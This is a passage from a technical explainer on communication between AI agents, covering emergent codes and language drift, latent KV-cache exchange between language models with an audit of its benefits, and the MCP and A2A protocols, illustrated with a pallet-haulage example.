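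An engineer with several scouts can compare their codes directly. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) compares the messages two agents send from the same starting conditions, averaging one minus the normalised edit distance between them. Two scouts score 1 if they use the same one-bit code and 0 if their codes are opposite. The engineer could use this score to catch an incompatible replacement scout before it sends a truck to the closed dock.

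### Translating a code

An engineer can start interpreting a code by testing which parts of a message matter. In 2020, Chaabouni and colleagues tested a three-symbol code for two attributes by keeping the symbol in one position and shuffling the others between messages. The receiver got the first attribute right 89% of the time from the third symbol alone, and the other attribute right 68% of the time from the second symbol alone. The first symbol was nearly useless alone, but the receiver needed it to resolve the remaining cases. The test showed what each position contributed, but not what each symbol meant.

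The engineer can build a dictionary by recording what human dock workers say over the radio and what the scout sends in the same situations. If workers say "take the left one" mostly when the left dock is open, and the scout sends 0 mostly then, the engineer can translate 0 as "take the left one". The translation captures only the part of a signal's meaning that people also express, so if the scout's choice of signal also depends on the light, it will leave that out. Agents that can tell two noise images apart may use signals for which people have no matching phrase. In 2019 Lowe and colleagues still considered translation into human language an open problem.

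Some recent work partly automates the interpretation of learned signals. *CtD* (2026) scores how much a set of messages shares with a matching set of natural-language phrases, after correcting for chance. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) searches messages for patterns that correspond to attributes of the images. Someone must choose the phrases or attributes first, so both methods can miss a meaning that nobody thought of.

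*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) translates agents' messages about images into captions without using matched examples. It finds that how well a code translates is related to how compositional it is. The translations are hard to judge because people can describe one image in many ways. Scores for matching the wording of a human caption correlated at only 0.26 with a score for how well the translation fitted the image. A translation could therefore be fluent and still get the sender's meaning wrong.

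### Training toward human language, and drift

Developers can also start from human language by training the scout on examples of what people say, so that its first messages are readable. They then let the pair improve through reward.

The reward does not preserve the meanings of words, since a pair of agents that swapped "left" and "right" would get the same reward. If training on human examples stops and training on reward continues, the meanings can change, which is called *language drift*. Drift is harder to notice than an unreadable code because "left dock, dry" still looks like English after the pair has begun to use it for a wet ramp.

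Bouchacourt and Baroni observed a related drift inside their networks, although their agents never used human language. They compared which images each network treated as similar. In the same-photograph game, the similarities in successful pairs of networks matched each other almost perfectly (0.98) but matched those in the original image data only weakly (0.33). For example, two photographs of avocados became less alike to the sender, while a cabin and a telephone became nearly identical. The few pairs that failed to communicate stayed closer to the original data.

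Mixing human examples into the later training keeps the words' meanings stable, but only in situations the examples cover. The engineer can also save a copy of the truck agent before the reward training and periodically send it the scout's new messages. If the current truck still finds the open dock but the old copy no longer does, the meanings have drifted.

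## Letting language models communicate without ordinary text

Two language models already share a language, so they don't have to build a code from nothing as the scout and the truck did. Their developers may still want something shorter or faster than ordinary sentences. The models can develop their own words and conventions, or they can send each other the numbers they compute internally instead of words, which researchers call latent communication.

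### Conventions and invented words

Ashery and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had small groups of language models play a naming game. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* summarises the rules. In each round, two randomly chosen agents independently pick a word from a short list, earning a reward if the words match and a penalty if they don't. After repeated rounds, the whole group uses the same word, which can be one that a single agent would be unlikely to pick. An engineer who asks one agent whether it prefers "bay" or "dock" may therefore wrongly predict which word a group of copies will use.

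In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) let four models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL, make up new words while playing a referential game. The models received instructions but no training for the game. It used ten images, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The images were flags, photographs, and computer-generated scenes of simple shapes.

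With up to 100 words of ordinary English, GPT-4o agents found 97% of the flags, 100% of the photographs and 95% of the scenes. When limited to one word, they found 78%, 91% and 50%. Under the one-word limit, GPT-4o invented words without being asked, such as "Surfdog" for a photograph, while Qwen2-VL invented none. New words made up 46% of GPT-4o's flag descriptions and 64% of its scene descriptions.

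Carmeli and colleagues then told the sender to write a short dictionary for the ten images and use it. With descriptions of about ten characters, GPT-4o agents found 89% of the flags, compared with 79% in ordinary English. They also did better on the photographs, but the dictionaries were often too small for scenes containing several objects. Receivers that didn't know about the invented language did much worse, losing 30 to 40 percentage points on the scenes.

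The dictionary is the main practical difference from a code learned through reward. One sender defined "snarp" as a "zorp" close to a "plok", and defined both of those words in English. Anyone with the dictionary can read the messages, but nobody wrote one for the scout's code.

Copies of one model can also partly interpret each other's invented words. Without the dictionary, 15 people identified the right flag from one invented word 43% of the time, compared with 71% for a GPT-4o receiver. Even when the researchers asked for a code that outsiders couldn't follow, receivers running the sender's own model generally decoded it better than other models did. A scout and a truck from separate training runs don't have this advantage.

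### Handing over a KV cache

Suppose carrier B runs two agents on the same model. A planner reads the truck schedule and works out when a truck could fetch the pallet, and a quoting agent then writes the bid. Normally the planner writes out its findings one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the quoting agent processes all those tokens again. Carrier B could avoid this work by passing the planner's KV cache to the quoting agent.

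A language model consists of a stack of layers. At each layer, every token gets a *key*, which later tokens use to judge how relevant it is, and a *value*, which holds what they take from it. To produce the next token, the layer computes a query q from the newest token, compares it with all the keys, and takes a weighted average of the values:

```
output = softmax(q · Kᵀ / √d) · V
```

K and V contain the keys and values of all the tokens so far, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to 1. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them.

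Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Primitives*, describe a handover that would work like this for carrier B:

1. The planner processes its instructions, the schedule and its own conclusions. If these come to 1,500 tokens, its cache holds 1,500 keys and 1,500 values at every layer.
2. The quoting agent processes its own instructions, say 200 tokens.
3. At each layer, the software appends the planner's keys and values to the quoting agent's.
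4. The software renumbers the planner's tokens from 201 to 1,700. Many models mark a token's position by rotating its key, so the software has to rotate each key to match its new position.
5. The quoting agent starts writing, and can draw on the planner's tokens without having processed them.

The result only approximates what the quoting agent would have computed from the text, because the planner built its cache without seeing the quoting agent's instructions.

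The two agents need the same model because a key works only with queries from the same layer and the same trained weights. Two separately trained models with the same number of layers could still represent "17:00" by very different numbers. Jin and colleagues therefore used only copies of one model. Carrier B could not send its cache to a buyer that runs a different model, and it could not extract a cache from a commercial model that returns only text.

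Caches are also large. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) puts the size at 144 KiB per token for Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model. At that rate, the planner's 1,500 tokens would take up about 211 MiB, while the same findings in text might fit in a few kilobytes.

### Embeddings, hidden states and caches

Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of 18 methods, compares three things that a sender can pass on:

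| What the sender passes on | What it contains | What the models need in common |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | The vector that represents a token when it enters the model | The table of input vectors |
| Hidden state | A layer's output for a token, which reflects the context | A similar model |
| KV cache | The keys and values of every token at every layer | The same model, or a trained translator |

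Suppose the planner thinks a price of 390 has a 60% chance of covering its costs and 420 a 40% chance. A short text message would probably include only one price. A method called CIPHER instead sends an average of the embeddings of possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Hidden states also carry results of the model's intermediate computation, and a cache lets the receiver access individual earlier tokens.

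Liu estimates that one token carries at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state takes up more than 40,000 bits. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of sending hidden states, because a message contains many tokens and much of a hidden state's storage may hold nothing the receiver can use.

### Cache-to-Cache and LatentMAS

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a translator between different models. Both models read the same question. At each layer, a network called a fuser combines their caches and adds the result to the receiver's own:

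```
new cache = receiver's cache + F(receiver's cache, sender's cache)
```

A trained gate controls which layers get the addition. The software matches the two models' tokens by their text and pairs their layers starting from the last. Training adjusts only the fuser, using gradients from the receiver's errors. For the smallest pair of models, the fuser has 478 million parameters, compared with 596 million in the receiver.

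Fu and colleagues compared Cache-to-Cache with a sender that writes its analysis as text. On four multiple-choice tests, it was 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points more accurate on average, depending on the sender. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender, the small receiver scored 35.5% alone on a general knowledge test, 41.0% with text and 42.9% with the fused cache. The time per question fell from 1.52 seconds with text to 0.40 seconds with the fused cache, mainly because the sender no longer had to write about 80 tokens.

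Much of the gain came without a second model's knowledge. The receiver averaged 41.5% across the four tests after ordinary fine-tuning, 46.4% with a fuser that paired it with a copy of itself, and 48.0% with a different model as the sender.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentMAS, whose agents do their intermediate reasoning, as well as their communication, without words. It needs no training. A model normally uses its final hidden state to choose the next token. LatentMAS instead uses a matrix to make that state resemble an ordinary input vector, then feeds it back in as the next input. An agent takes up to 80 such steps and then passes its cache to the next agent. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic and a refiner pass caches along a chain, and only the final solver writes text.

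Zou and colleagues report that this chain was on average 2.8% more accurate than the same chain using text across nine tests of reasoning and coding. It was also four times as fast and produced 71% fewer output tokens. When several specialists reported to a summariser, the accuracy gain was 4.6%. The paper's headline gain of 14.6% is measured against a single model, not against agents that exchange text. Individual results varied. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 88.2% on school mathematics, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 69.5% to 74.6% on one coding test.

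Zou and colleagues also prove that the handover is lossless, meaning the receiver gets the same result as if it had taken in the sender's outputs directly. The proof doesn't show that the receiver uses those outputs.

### Swapping the cache

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by giving the receiver the cache from a different question. That cache is still well formed, so if accuracy doesn't fall, the gain can't come from what the sender worked out about the current question.

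They ran the test in two situations. In the first, the sender was given four invented facts, such as which name went with which seven-letter code word, and the receiver had to answer a multiple-choice question about them with four options. In the second, the receiver answered questions from standard benchmarks, which it could attempt without the sender's help. The table shows accuracy for LatentMAS with Qwen3-8B on the invented facts and on a medical benchmark. Unreadable answers counted as wrong, so scores can fall below the 25% expected from guessing.

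| Cache the receiver gets | Invented facts | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| From the right question | 100% | 75.2% |
| From another question | 11% | 74.8% |
| All zeros | 2% | 60.5% |

The results with invented facts show that a cache can carry information very reliably. When the receiver got the cache for a different question, it gave that question's answer about 64% of the time, so it was clearly using the cache.

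On the medical questions, a cache from a different question worked about as well as the right one. Replacing the cache with zeros reduced accuracy by 14.7 points, so the receiver benefited from having a normal cache, but it didn't seem to matter which question it came from. A researcher who compared only the right cache with zeros could easily have credited the difference to the sender's reasoning.

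Cheng and colleagues repeated the standard tests with three sizes of Qwen3. In all seven combinations of model and test, any benefit from having the right cache was smaller than the 2.8-point gain over text that Zou and colleagues had reported. Only one combination showed a clear benefit, of 1.5 points. They detected no benefit with a model from another family, but the results were too uncertain to rule out one of that size.

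This undermines the explanation for LatentMAS's accuracy gains more than the gains themselves. The audit didn't compare caches with text, and its findings don't affect the reported speed-up. Two of its three standard tests also used questions from public training sets. If the receiver had memorised some of the answers, it would have needed less help from the sender, which would hide a benefit.

Cache-to-Cache did worse on the invented facts. The receiver got about 23% right whether it received the correct cache or one from a different question, so the audit detected no transfer of the private information. This may be because Fu and colleagues trained the fuser with both models reading the same text. Cheng and colleagues also tested only one released version. KVComm, which sends the cache from only some layers, did transfer information, but accuracy was only about nine points higher with the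 correct cache than with the wrong one.

For carrier B, the audit suggests passing a cache when the planner has read a schedule that the quoting agent hasn't seen. The carrier's engineers can test the channel by replacing that cache with one the planner produced for a different pallet. If the quotes don't change, the quoting agent isn't using the plan.

### Sending less of the cache

If the receiver needs only a few facts, most of a full cache is wasted. Rossi and colleagues gave three agents different Wikipedia pages, at least 120,000 tokens in all, and had them report to a fourth. When they sent full caches from Qwen3-8B, the fourth agent never had enough room to write its answer.

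The CacheBack method first sends the receiver's question to the other agents. Each agent measures which parts of its material get the most attention from the words of the question, and sends only those. When the agents sent a quarter of their material, Qwen3-8B answered 55.3% of 50 questions correctly, compared with 40.7% when they wrote reports. The median time fell from 612 to 192 seconds. The audit found that caches help when the receiver lacks the information, as it did here.

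In *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) send the key-value cache from a single layer instead of all layers. They report that this reduces the data sent by a factor of 28 to 36 and raises accuracy by up to 23.3 points. They suggest that leaving out the other layers may filter out distracting information.

### What an observer loses

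Suppose carrier B's bid assumes that the buyer will wrap the pallet, and the buyer disagrees. If the planner had written a report, an engineer could see whether the mistake was in the plan or in the quote. With LatentMAS, the engineer has only the schedule that went in and the bid that came out. The planner's reasoning steps never corresponded to any words, so there is no text to recover. The engineer also couldn't tell by reading the cache whether somebody had tampered with it.

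Zou and colleagues offer a "debug mode" that translates an agent's latent steps into readable text. This could help an engineer find a mistake, but someone would still have to check that the translation matches what the next agent used.

A cache doesn't keep the content private, either. In the audit, a receiver answered every question about the sender's private facts from the cache alone, and anyone who intercepts a cache and has the same model could probably do the same. This is evidence against Fu and colleagues' suggestion that sending caches without explicit text could limit exposure.

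Most hybrid designs keep text where people or other companies need it. Liu recommends text for final answers and justifications, and latent communication for intermediate messages between closely connected agents. Jin and colleagues use caches inside a group of agents that looks like one ordinary agent from outside. Other designs use both text and latent communication in the same channel. *A Token/KV-Cache Communication Media Selection and Resource Allocation Strategy for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) treats the choice between tokens and caches as part of allocating network resources. CacheBack can send selected source passages as ordinary tokens, which a person could read, and use vectors only for reasoning steps that have no words.

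Carrier B could let its planner and quoting agent exchange caches and still send the buyer its price and conditions in text. To make disputes easier to settle, the planner could also log one line of text saying who is supposed to wrap the pallet. Generating that line would take a little time, and the engineers would have to test whether it agrees with the cache.

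## Connecting an agent to tools with MCP

Carrier B has to give the buyer a price in a form that the buyer's agent can use, however the carrier's agents communicate with each other. With MCP, the carrier can publish its quoting software as a tool for the buyer's language model to call.

### Host, client and server

The *host* is the AI application, here the buyer's software with its language model. Carrier B's quoting system is a *server*. The host creates a separate *client* to handle messages with each server, so a buyer connected to three carriers runs three clients.

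The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* lists as a design principle that servers cannot read the whole conversation or see into one another. The host keeps the conversation and sends each server only what it needs. Carrier B therefore has no direct way to see carrier A's price. But the buyer's model could write "carrier A offered 420" into a request to carrier B, and only the host could block that request.

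A server can offer three kinds of thing:

- A *tool* is a function that the model can call, such as `get_quote`.
- A *resource* is data that the client reads by its address, such as carrier B's terms of carriage.
- A *prompt* is a ready-made template for instructing the model, for example to compare haulage bids.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* describes tools as "model-controlled", because the model can find and call them on its own. It recommends that a person always be able to deny a call.

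A client can exchange JSON-RPC messages with a server on the same machine, such as one for the warehouse's stock list, through the server's standard input and output. For a remote server like carrier B's, the client sends each request as a separate HTTP POST to a single web address.

### From discovery to a price

Someone first has to give the host the address of carrier B's server, because MCP has no counterpart to FIPA's directory facilitator. According to an Internet-Draft published through the IETF, an internet standards body, agents have no standard way to find out which web domains run an MCP server. The draft proposes a fixed web path and a DNS record for this.

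The client can then send `server/discover`. Carrier B's server might answer:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "complete",
   "supportedVersions": ["2026-07-28"],
   "capabilities": {
     "tools": {},
     "extensions": {"io.modelcontextprotocol/tasks": {}}},
   "instructions": "Call get_quote before book_move.",
   "ttlMs": 3600000, "cacheScope": "public",
   "_meta": {"io.modelcontextprotocol/serverInfo":
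     {"name": "carrier-b", "version": "2.1"}}}}
```

The client learns which protocol version to use and that the server offers tools. It may reuse this answer for an hour (3,600,000 milliseconds). The `instructions` are advice for the model. The MCP specification's page *Discovery* requires every server to support this request but lets clients skip it. The page also warns that the protocol does not verify the name a server reports for itself.

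Next, the client sends `tools/list` and receives the available tools, including this one:

```json
{"name": "get_quote",
 "description": "Price in euros for moving pallets today. Does not book a truck.",
 "inputSchema": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "pallets": {"type": "integer"},
     "deadline": {"type": "string",
                  "description": "Latest arrival, HH:MM"}},
   "required": ["pallets", "deadline"]}}
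```

The host puts the tool definitions into the model's input, together with the buyer's instruction to get a pallet moved by 17:00. The model picks `get_quote` because the tool's description fits the job, and writes the arguments in the format the schema requires. If the description said only "Returns a quote", the model would have less information for choosing a tool.

All three carriers might call their tool `get_quote`, since names need to be unique only within one server. The host should then add a prefix of its own, as in `carrier-b.get_quote`, before showing the tools to the model. Servers should also list their tools in the same order each time, so the host can reuse cached work on that part of the model's input.

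The client turns the model's choice into an HTTP request:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_quote

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 3, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "get_quote",
   "arguments": {"pallets": 1, "deadline": "17:00"},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
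     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
       {"name": "warehouse-buyer", "version": "1.0"},
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
       "elicitation": {},
       "extensions": {"io.modelcontextprotocol/tasks": {}}}}}}
```

The headers repeat the version, method and tool name from the body, so carrier B's network equipment can route the request without parsing the JSON. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to reject a request with error -32020 if its headers and body don't match. Otherwise a gateway might approve a harmless `get_quote` in the header while the server carried out a `book_move` in the body.

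Every request must include the protocol version and the client's capabilities in its `_meta` field. The sample call in the Model Context Protocol project's release announcement (2026) leaves both out of `_meta`, so developers who copy it will get error -32602 from a server that follows the specification.

Carrier B's server replies:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 3,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "complete",
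   "content": [{"type": "text",
     "text": "390 euros if the pallet is wrapped. Quote q_7f3a."}],
   "structuredContent":
     {"price": 390, "currency": "EUR", "quote_id": "q_7f3a"},
   "isError": false}}
```

The host adds the text to the model's input, so the model can compare 390 with carrier A's 420. Other software can read the price from `structuredContent`. If carrier B has also published an output schema for the tool, the server must follow it, and the client can check that the price is a number.

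MCP also narrows how carrier C should decline, which plain JSON-RPC leaves open. MCP reserves JSON-RPC errors for problems such as an unknown tool or a malformed request. Business problems belong in a result marked `isError: true`, with text the model can act on. If carrier C has no truck before 18:00, the model can read that in the result and call the tool again with a later deadline. Carrier C's developers could still treat "no truck available" as an ordinary answer and leave `isError` false.

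### "Confirm 390 euros?"

Suppose the model now calls `book_move` with the quote's identifier, and carrier B wants the price confirmed before it sends a truck. Its server answers the call with a question:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 4,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "input_required",
   "inputRequests": {
     "confirm_price": {
       "method": "elicitation/create",
       "params": {
         "mode": "form",
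         "message": "Confirm 390 euros?",
         "requestedSchema": {
           "type": "object",
           "properties": {"confirmed": {"type": "boolean"}},
           "required": ["confirmed"]}}}},
   "requestState": "eyJxdW90ZSI6InFfN2YzYSJ9..."}}
```

*Elicitation* is MCP's term for asking the user for information. The original call ends here. Once someone at the warehouse has agreed, the client sends the whole call again with the answer attached:

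```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 5, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "book_move",
   "arguments": {"quote_id": "q_7f3a"},
   "inputResponses": {
     "confirm_price": {
       "action": "accept",
       "content": {"confirmed": true}}},
   "requestState": "eyJxdW90ZSI6InFfN2YzYSJ9..."}}
```

This excerpt leaves out `_meta`, which the real request must include. The retry has a new identifier because the protocol treats it as an independent request.

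Carrier B's server saves the state of the half-finished booking in the `requestState` string, and the client returns the string unchanged when it retries. The server doesn't have to store anything between requests, so any copy of it can handle the retry.

A dishonest client could edit the string, for example to change 390 to 39. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires servers to protect the string cryptographically when it affects access or business decisions. It also recommends a short expiry time and a check that the string belongs to the same caller and request. These measures don't stop the buyer from sending a valid retry twice, so if a second copy would book a second truck, carrier B's server has to record which confirmations it has used.

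Before this revision, a server could send the client its own request while the original call stayed open (Körbächer, 2026, *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*). Code written during the transition may also contain the outdated spelling `inputRequired`, which the Model Context Protocol project used when it announced the release candidate. The changelog for the final version has `input_required`. The difference matters because a client must reject any result type it does not recognise.

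### The move as a task

Moving the pallet takes over an hour, which is too long to keep an HTTP request open. MCP's Tasks extension lets carrier B's server answer the confirmed booking with a *task*, a record of the job that the client can check later:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 5,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "task",
   "taskId": "5f0c1b7e-93d4-4a52-b8a6-0d6e2f41c7aa",
   "status": "working",
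   "createdAt": "2026-10-07T15:10:00Z",
   "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-10-07T15:10:00Z",
   "ttlMs": 14400000, "pollIntervalMs": 60000}}
```

The server decides whether to turn a call into a task, but it may do so only if the client has declared support for the extension in that request. It must save the task before it replies, so that the client's first check finds it.

The client now sends `tasks/get` with the task's identifier about once a minute, as `pollIntervalMs` suggests. If the pallet arrives at 16:50, that makes about 100 requests. The client can avoid most of them by opening a stream on which the server may announce changes. The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* defines five states:

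| Status | In the warehouse |
|---|---|
| `working` | The truck is on its way |
| `input_required` | Carrier B needs to know which dock to use |
| `completed` | The tool has returned its final result |
| `failed` | A JSON-RPC error stopped the call |
| `cancelled` | Carrier B has stopped the job |

When the status is `input_required`, the response to `tasks/get` contains the question, and the client replies with `tasks/update`. When the status is `completed`, the response contains the result that `book_move` would otherwise have returned directly.

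A breakdown on the road is not a JSON-RPC error, so the task still ends as `completed`, with a result marked `isError: true`. A buyer who checks only for a `failed` status will miss the breakdown.

As in FIPA-ACL, the buyer can't be sure that cancelling will work. The server has to acknowledge `tasks/cancel`, but it does not have to stop the truck, and the task may still end as `completed`.

Tasks first appeared as an experimental feature in November 2025. In that version, the client had to fetch the result with a separate request, and questions during a task still blocked the connection (Vaswani, 2026, *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*). The redesign also removed the request that listed all tasks, because without sessions the server had no natural way to limit the list to one client's tasks.

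### Why MCP dropped sessions

In the version of 25 November 2025, a client began by sending its protocol version and capabilities in an `initialize` request. A remote server could reply with a session identifier, which the client repeated in an `Mcp-Session-Id` header on every later request. This tied the buyer to one copy of carrier B's server unless the copies shared their session data. Routing requests by tool name was also awkward because the name appeared only in the JSON body.

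The 2026-07-28 version removed the `initialize` handshake and the session header. Each request now contains the information that the handshake used to establish. It also removed the ability to resume a broken response stream. If the connection drops while carrier B's server is streaming its answer to `book_move`, the server must treat this as a cancellation, and the client has to send the call again under a new identifier. Carrier B may already have booked the truck, so its server should recognise the repeated `quote_id` and avoid booking another.

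Three older features are now deprecated, which means that they still work but new software should not use them:

| Feature | What it did | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Roots | Told the server which directories to work in | Tool arguments, resource addresses or server settings |
| Sampling | Let the server use the client's language model | The server's own access to a model provider |
| Logging | Sent the server's log messages to the client | Standard error output, or the monitoring standard OpenTelemetry |

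The project guarantees at least twelve months between deprecation and removal, so these features should keep working until at least July 2027.

Carrier B's server could use Sampling to have the buyer's model summarise a damage report, and the buyer would pay for the tokens. Once Sampling is gone, the server's developer will need an account with a model provider and will pay instead, as noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* points out. Jones (2026), in *MCP Is Growing Up*, supports narrowing what the protocol covers but concedes that losing Sampling can make systems harder to move between model providers.

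### Where the state went

The warehouse job still has a history, which the client and server now keep track of through explicit identifiers and strings:

| What has to last | Where it is kept | What the client sends |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation with the model | The host | Only what a call needs |
| Carrier B's quote | Carrier B's database | `quote_id`, as an ordinary argument |
| The half-finished booking | The `requestState` string | The same string, unchanged |
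| The pallet's progress | The task on carrier B's side | `taskId` |

The model has to copy `quote_id` from one call to the next. The project says this often works better than hidden session data, because the model can see the identifier and use it with other tools. The project bases this on its own experience and gives no measurements. If the model loses the identifier or copies it wrongly, it can't book the quote. The server should then return an error that explains what went wrong, so that the model can ask for a new quote.

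An unauthorized caller can also obtain a visible identifier. If carrier B's server can identify its callers, it should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the quote.

Tasks bring back some of the old routing problem. The client has to put the task's identifier in the `Mcp-Name` header so that a load balancer can find the copy of the server that holds the task. *Tasks* says this is typically necessary for the request to work. Carrier B can handle a price request on any copy, but for a booking in progress it may again need to use a particular copy or have its copies share storage.

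### Versions, governance and adoption

These are the five versions so far:

| Version | A change relevant here |
|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | First version, with an HTTP transport that is now deprecated |
| 2025-03-26 | The current HTTP transport, with optional sessions |
| 2025-06-18 | A header that states the protocol version |
| 2025-11-25 | Tasks, as an experimental feature |
| 2026-07-28 | Self-contained requests, with Tasks as an extension |

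As of October 2026, the latest version of the Model Context Protocol is 2026-07-28, and the draft of the next version has essentially the same rules for tools.

The protocol is now under the Agentic AI Foundation, where Jones is a vice-president. Contributors propose changes in documents called Specification Enhancement Proposals. A proposal that changes the standard now cannot become final until the project's conformance suite includes a test for it. Jones argues that without such tests, a standard can gradually become whatever the largest implementation does. The tests can show that two programs exchange messages correctly, but not that carrier B is quoting honest prices.

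The available adoption figures come from organisations with a stake in MCP. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic reported that downloads of MCP's software development kits had passed 400 million a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. It also listed more than 950 servers in the directory for its Claude products. On the same day, the MCP project reported nearly 500 million monthly downloads of its main kits.

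Such numbers show that many developers build with MCP, but they overstate the number of users because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly. Honeycomb, a monitoring company quoted in the project's announcement, gave a figure closer to actual use. It said that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month, though this is only one company's experience.

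### What MCP leaves open

A model works out what a tool does from the tool's name, description and schemas. The schema for `get_quote` can require `price` to be a number, but unless carrier B states whether 390 includes tax, the buyer's model has to guess. MCP also lets servers attach annotations about how a tool behaves, but clients must not trust these annotations unless they trust the server.

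MCP also doesn't define what a reply commits anyone to. Carrier B's quote of 390 euros would be a binding proposal in FIPA's Contract Net, but in MCP it is the output of a function. The buyer's "yes" to "Confirm 390 euros?" sets a form field to true, and the two companies' terms of business determine whether they now have a contract.

The two sides are also unequal. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* specifies that all requests go from client to server. Carrier B's server can send a question only in reply to a call or during a task, and can send notifications only on a stream the client has opened. If a truck becomes free and carrier B could do the job for 370, it has to wait for the buyer to call again before it can offer that price.

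For carrier B to send an offer without being asked, the buyer would have to run its own MCP server with a tool such as `receive_offer`, and carrier B would need a client. In MCP, the offer would be an unrelated tool call, so the developers would have to add their own identifier to link the new offer of 370 to the earlier bid of 390.

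## Delegating work to another agent with A2A

With A2A, the buyer describes the job to carrier B's own agent, which decides how to do it, whereas with MCP the buyer's model has to choose which of carrier B's functions to call at each step. A job can involve both protocols, since carrier B's agent may use MCP to reach its own dispatch system.

A2A treats the partner as an *opaque agent*. The buyer sees only what carrier B publishes about itself and how the job is progressing, not carrier B's tools, memory, model or plans. Carrier B can therefore keep its costs private, or replace its language model with a hand-written program without telling anyone. It could also subcontract the job, possibly without the buyer ever finding out.

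### The four objects

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls the buyer's side the client and carrier B's side the server. They exchange four main kinds of object:

- An *Agent Card* is a JSON file in which carrier B states its agent's skills, its addresses and how callers must prove who they are.
- A *task* is a unit of work with an identifier, a state and results.
- A *message* is one turn in the conversation. It consists of parts, and each part holds text, the bytes of a file, a link to a file, or structured data.
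- An *artifact* is a result of the task, such as a delivery record. It consists of the same kinds of part.

Carrier B should put its results in artifacts, because A2A doesn't guarantee that the buyer will receive every message. A client that loses its connection may miss some, and the server decides which messages to keep in the task's history.

### Reading carrier B's card

The buyer's software fetches the card from a fixed path on carrier B's domain, `https://carrier-b.example/.well-known/agent-card.json`:

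```json
{"name": "Carrier B haulage agent",
 "description": "Carries out local pallet moves.",
 "version": "3.2.0",
 "supportedInterfaces": [
   {"url": "https://grpc.carrier-b.example/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "GRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0"},
   {"url": "https://carrier-b.example/a2a/rpc",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0"}],
 "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true},
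 "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain", "application/json"],
 "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json", "application/pdf"],
 "skills": [
   {"id": "move-pallet", "name": "Pallet moves",
    "description": "Moves pallets between local sites the same day.",
    "tags": ["haulage", "pallets"],
    "examples": ["Move one pallet to the north dock by 17:00"]}]}
```

This excerpt leaves out the authentication requirements and the optional signature.

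Each interface combines an address, a protocol version and a *binding*, which is how A2A's operations travel over the network. The three official bindings are JSON-RPC, gRPC (which sends compact binary messages) and HTTP+JSON (which gives each operation its own web address). Carrier B prefers gRPC, so it lists that first. The buyer's client supports only JSON-RPC, so it uses the second entry. It loses no features, because an agent must offer the same operations over every binding it lists. Ghumare's practical guide *A2A v1.0* (2026) recommends gRPC inside one cluster of machines and HTTP+JSON for developers testing from a command line, and finds that JSON-RPC has the widest client support.

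The fixed path helps only if the buyer already knows carrier B's domain. A2A has no standard registry, so the buyer's company has to keep its own list of carriers or rely on someone else's catalogue. In FIPA, the directory facilitator kept such a list.

The skills have no formal meaning. Carrier B must give each one an identifier, a name, a description and tags, and may add examples, but nothing defines whether "pallet moves" includes loading. Another haulier could tag the same service `freight`. Ghumare points out that matching a job to an agent therefore takes a language model or a routing table that the buyer's developers write.

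A skill is also less precise than an MCP tool because it has no input schema. Carrier B can state that it accepts JSON, but the card has no standard way to specify which fields it expects.

### From request to delivery record

Suppose the two companies have already agreed on 390 euros. The buyer's client sends the job, along with its credentials, which this excerpt omits:

```http
POST /a2a/rpc HTTP/1.1
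Host: carrier-b.example
Content-Type: application/json
A2A-Version: 1.0

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "SendMessage",
 "params": {
   "message": {
     "messageId": "m-1", "role": "ROLE_USER",
     "parts": [{"text":
       "Move pallet 17 to the north dock by 17:00, for 390 euros."}]},
   "configuration": {"returnImmediately": true}}}
```

`ROLE_USER` means only that the message goes from client to server, so it applies even though the sender is a program. Carrier B's agent could answer a simple question with a message and no task. For this job, it creates a task:

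```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1,
 "result": {"task": {
   "id": "task-81", "contextId": "ctx-9",
   "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_WORKING"}}}}
```

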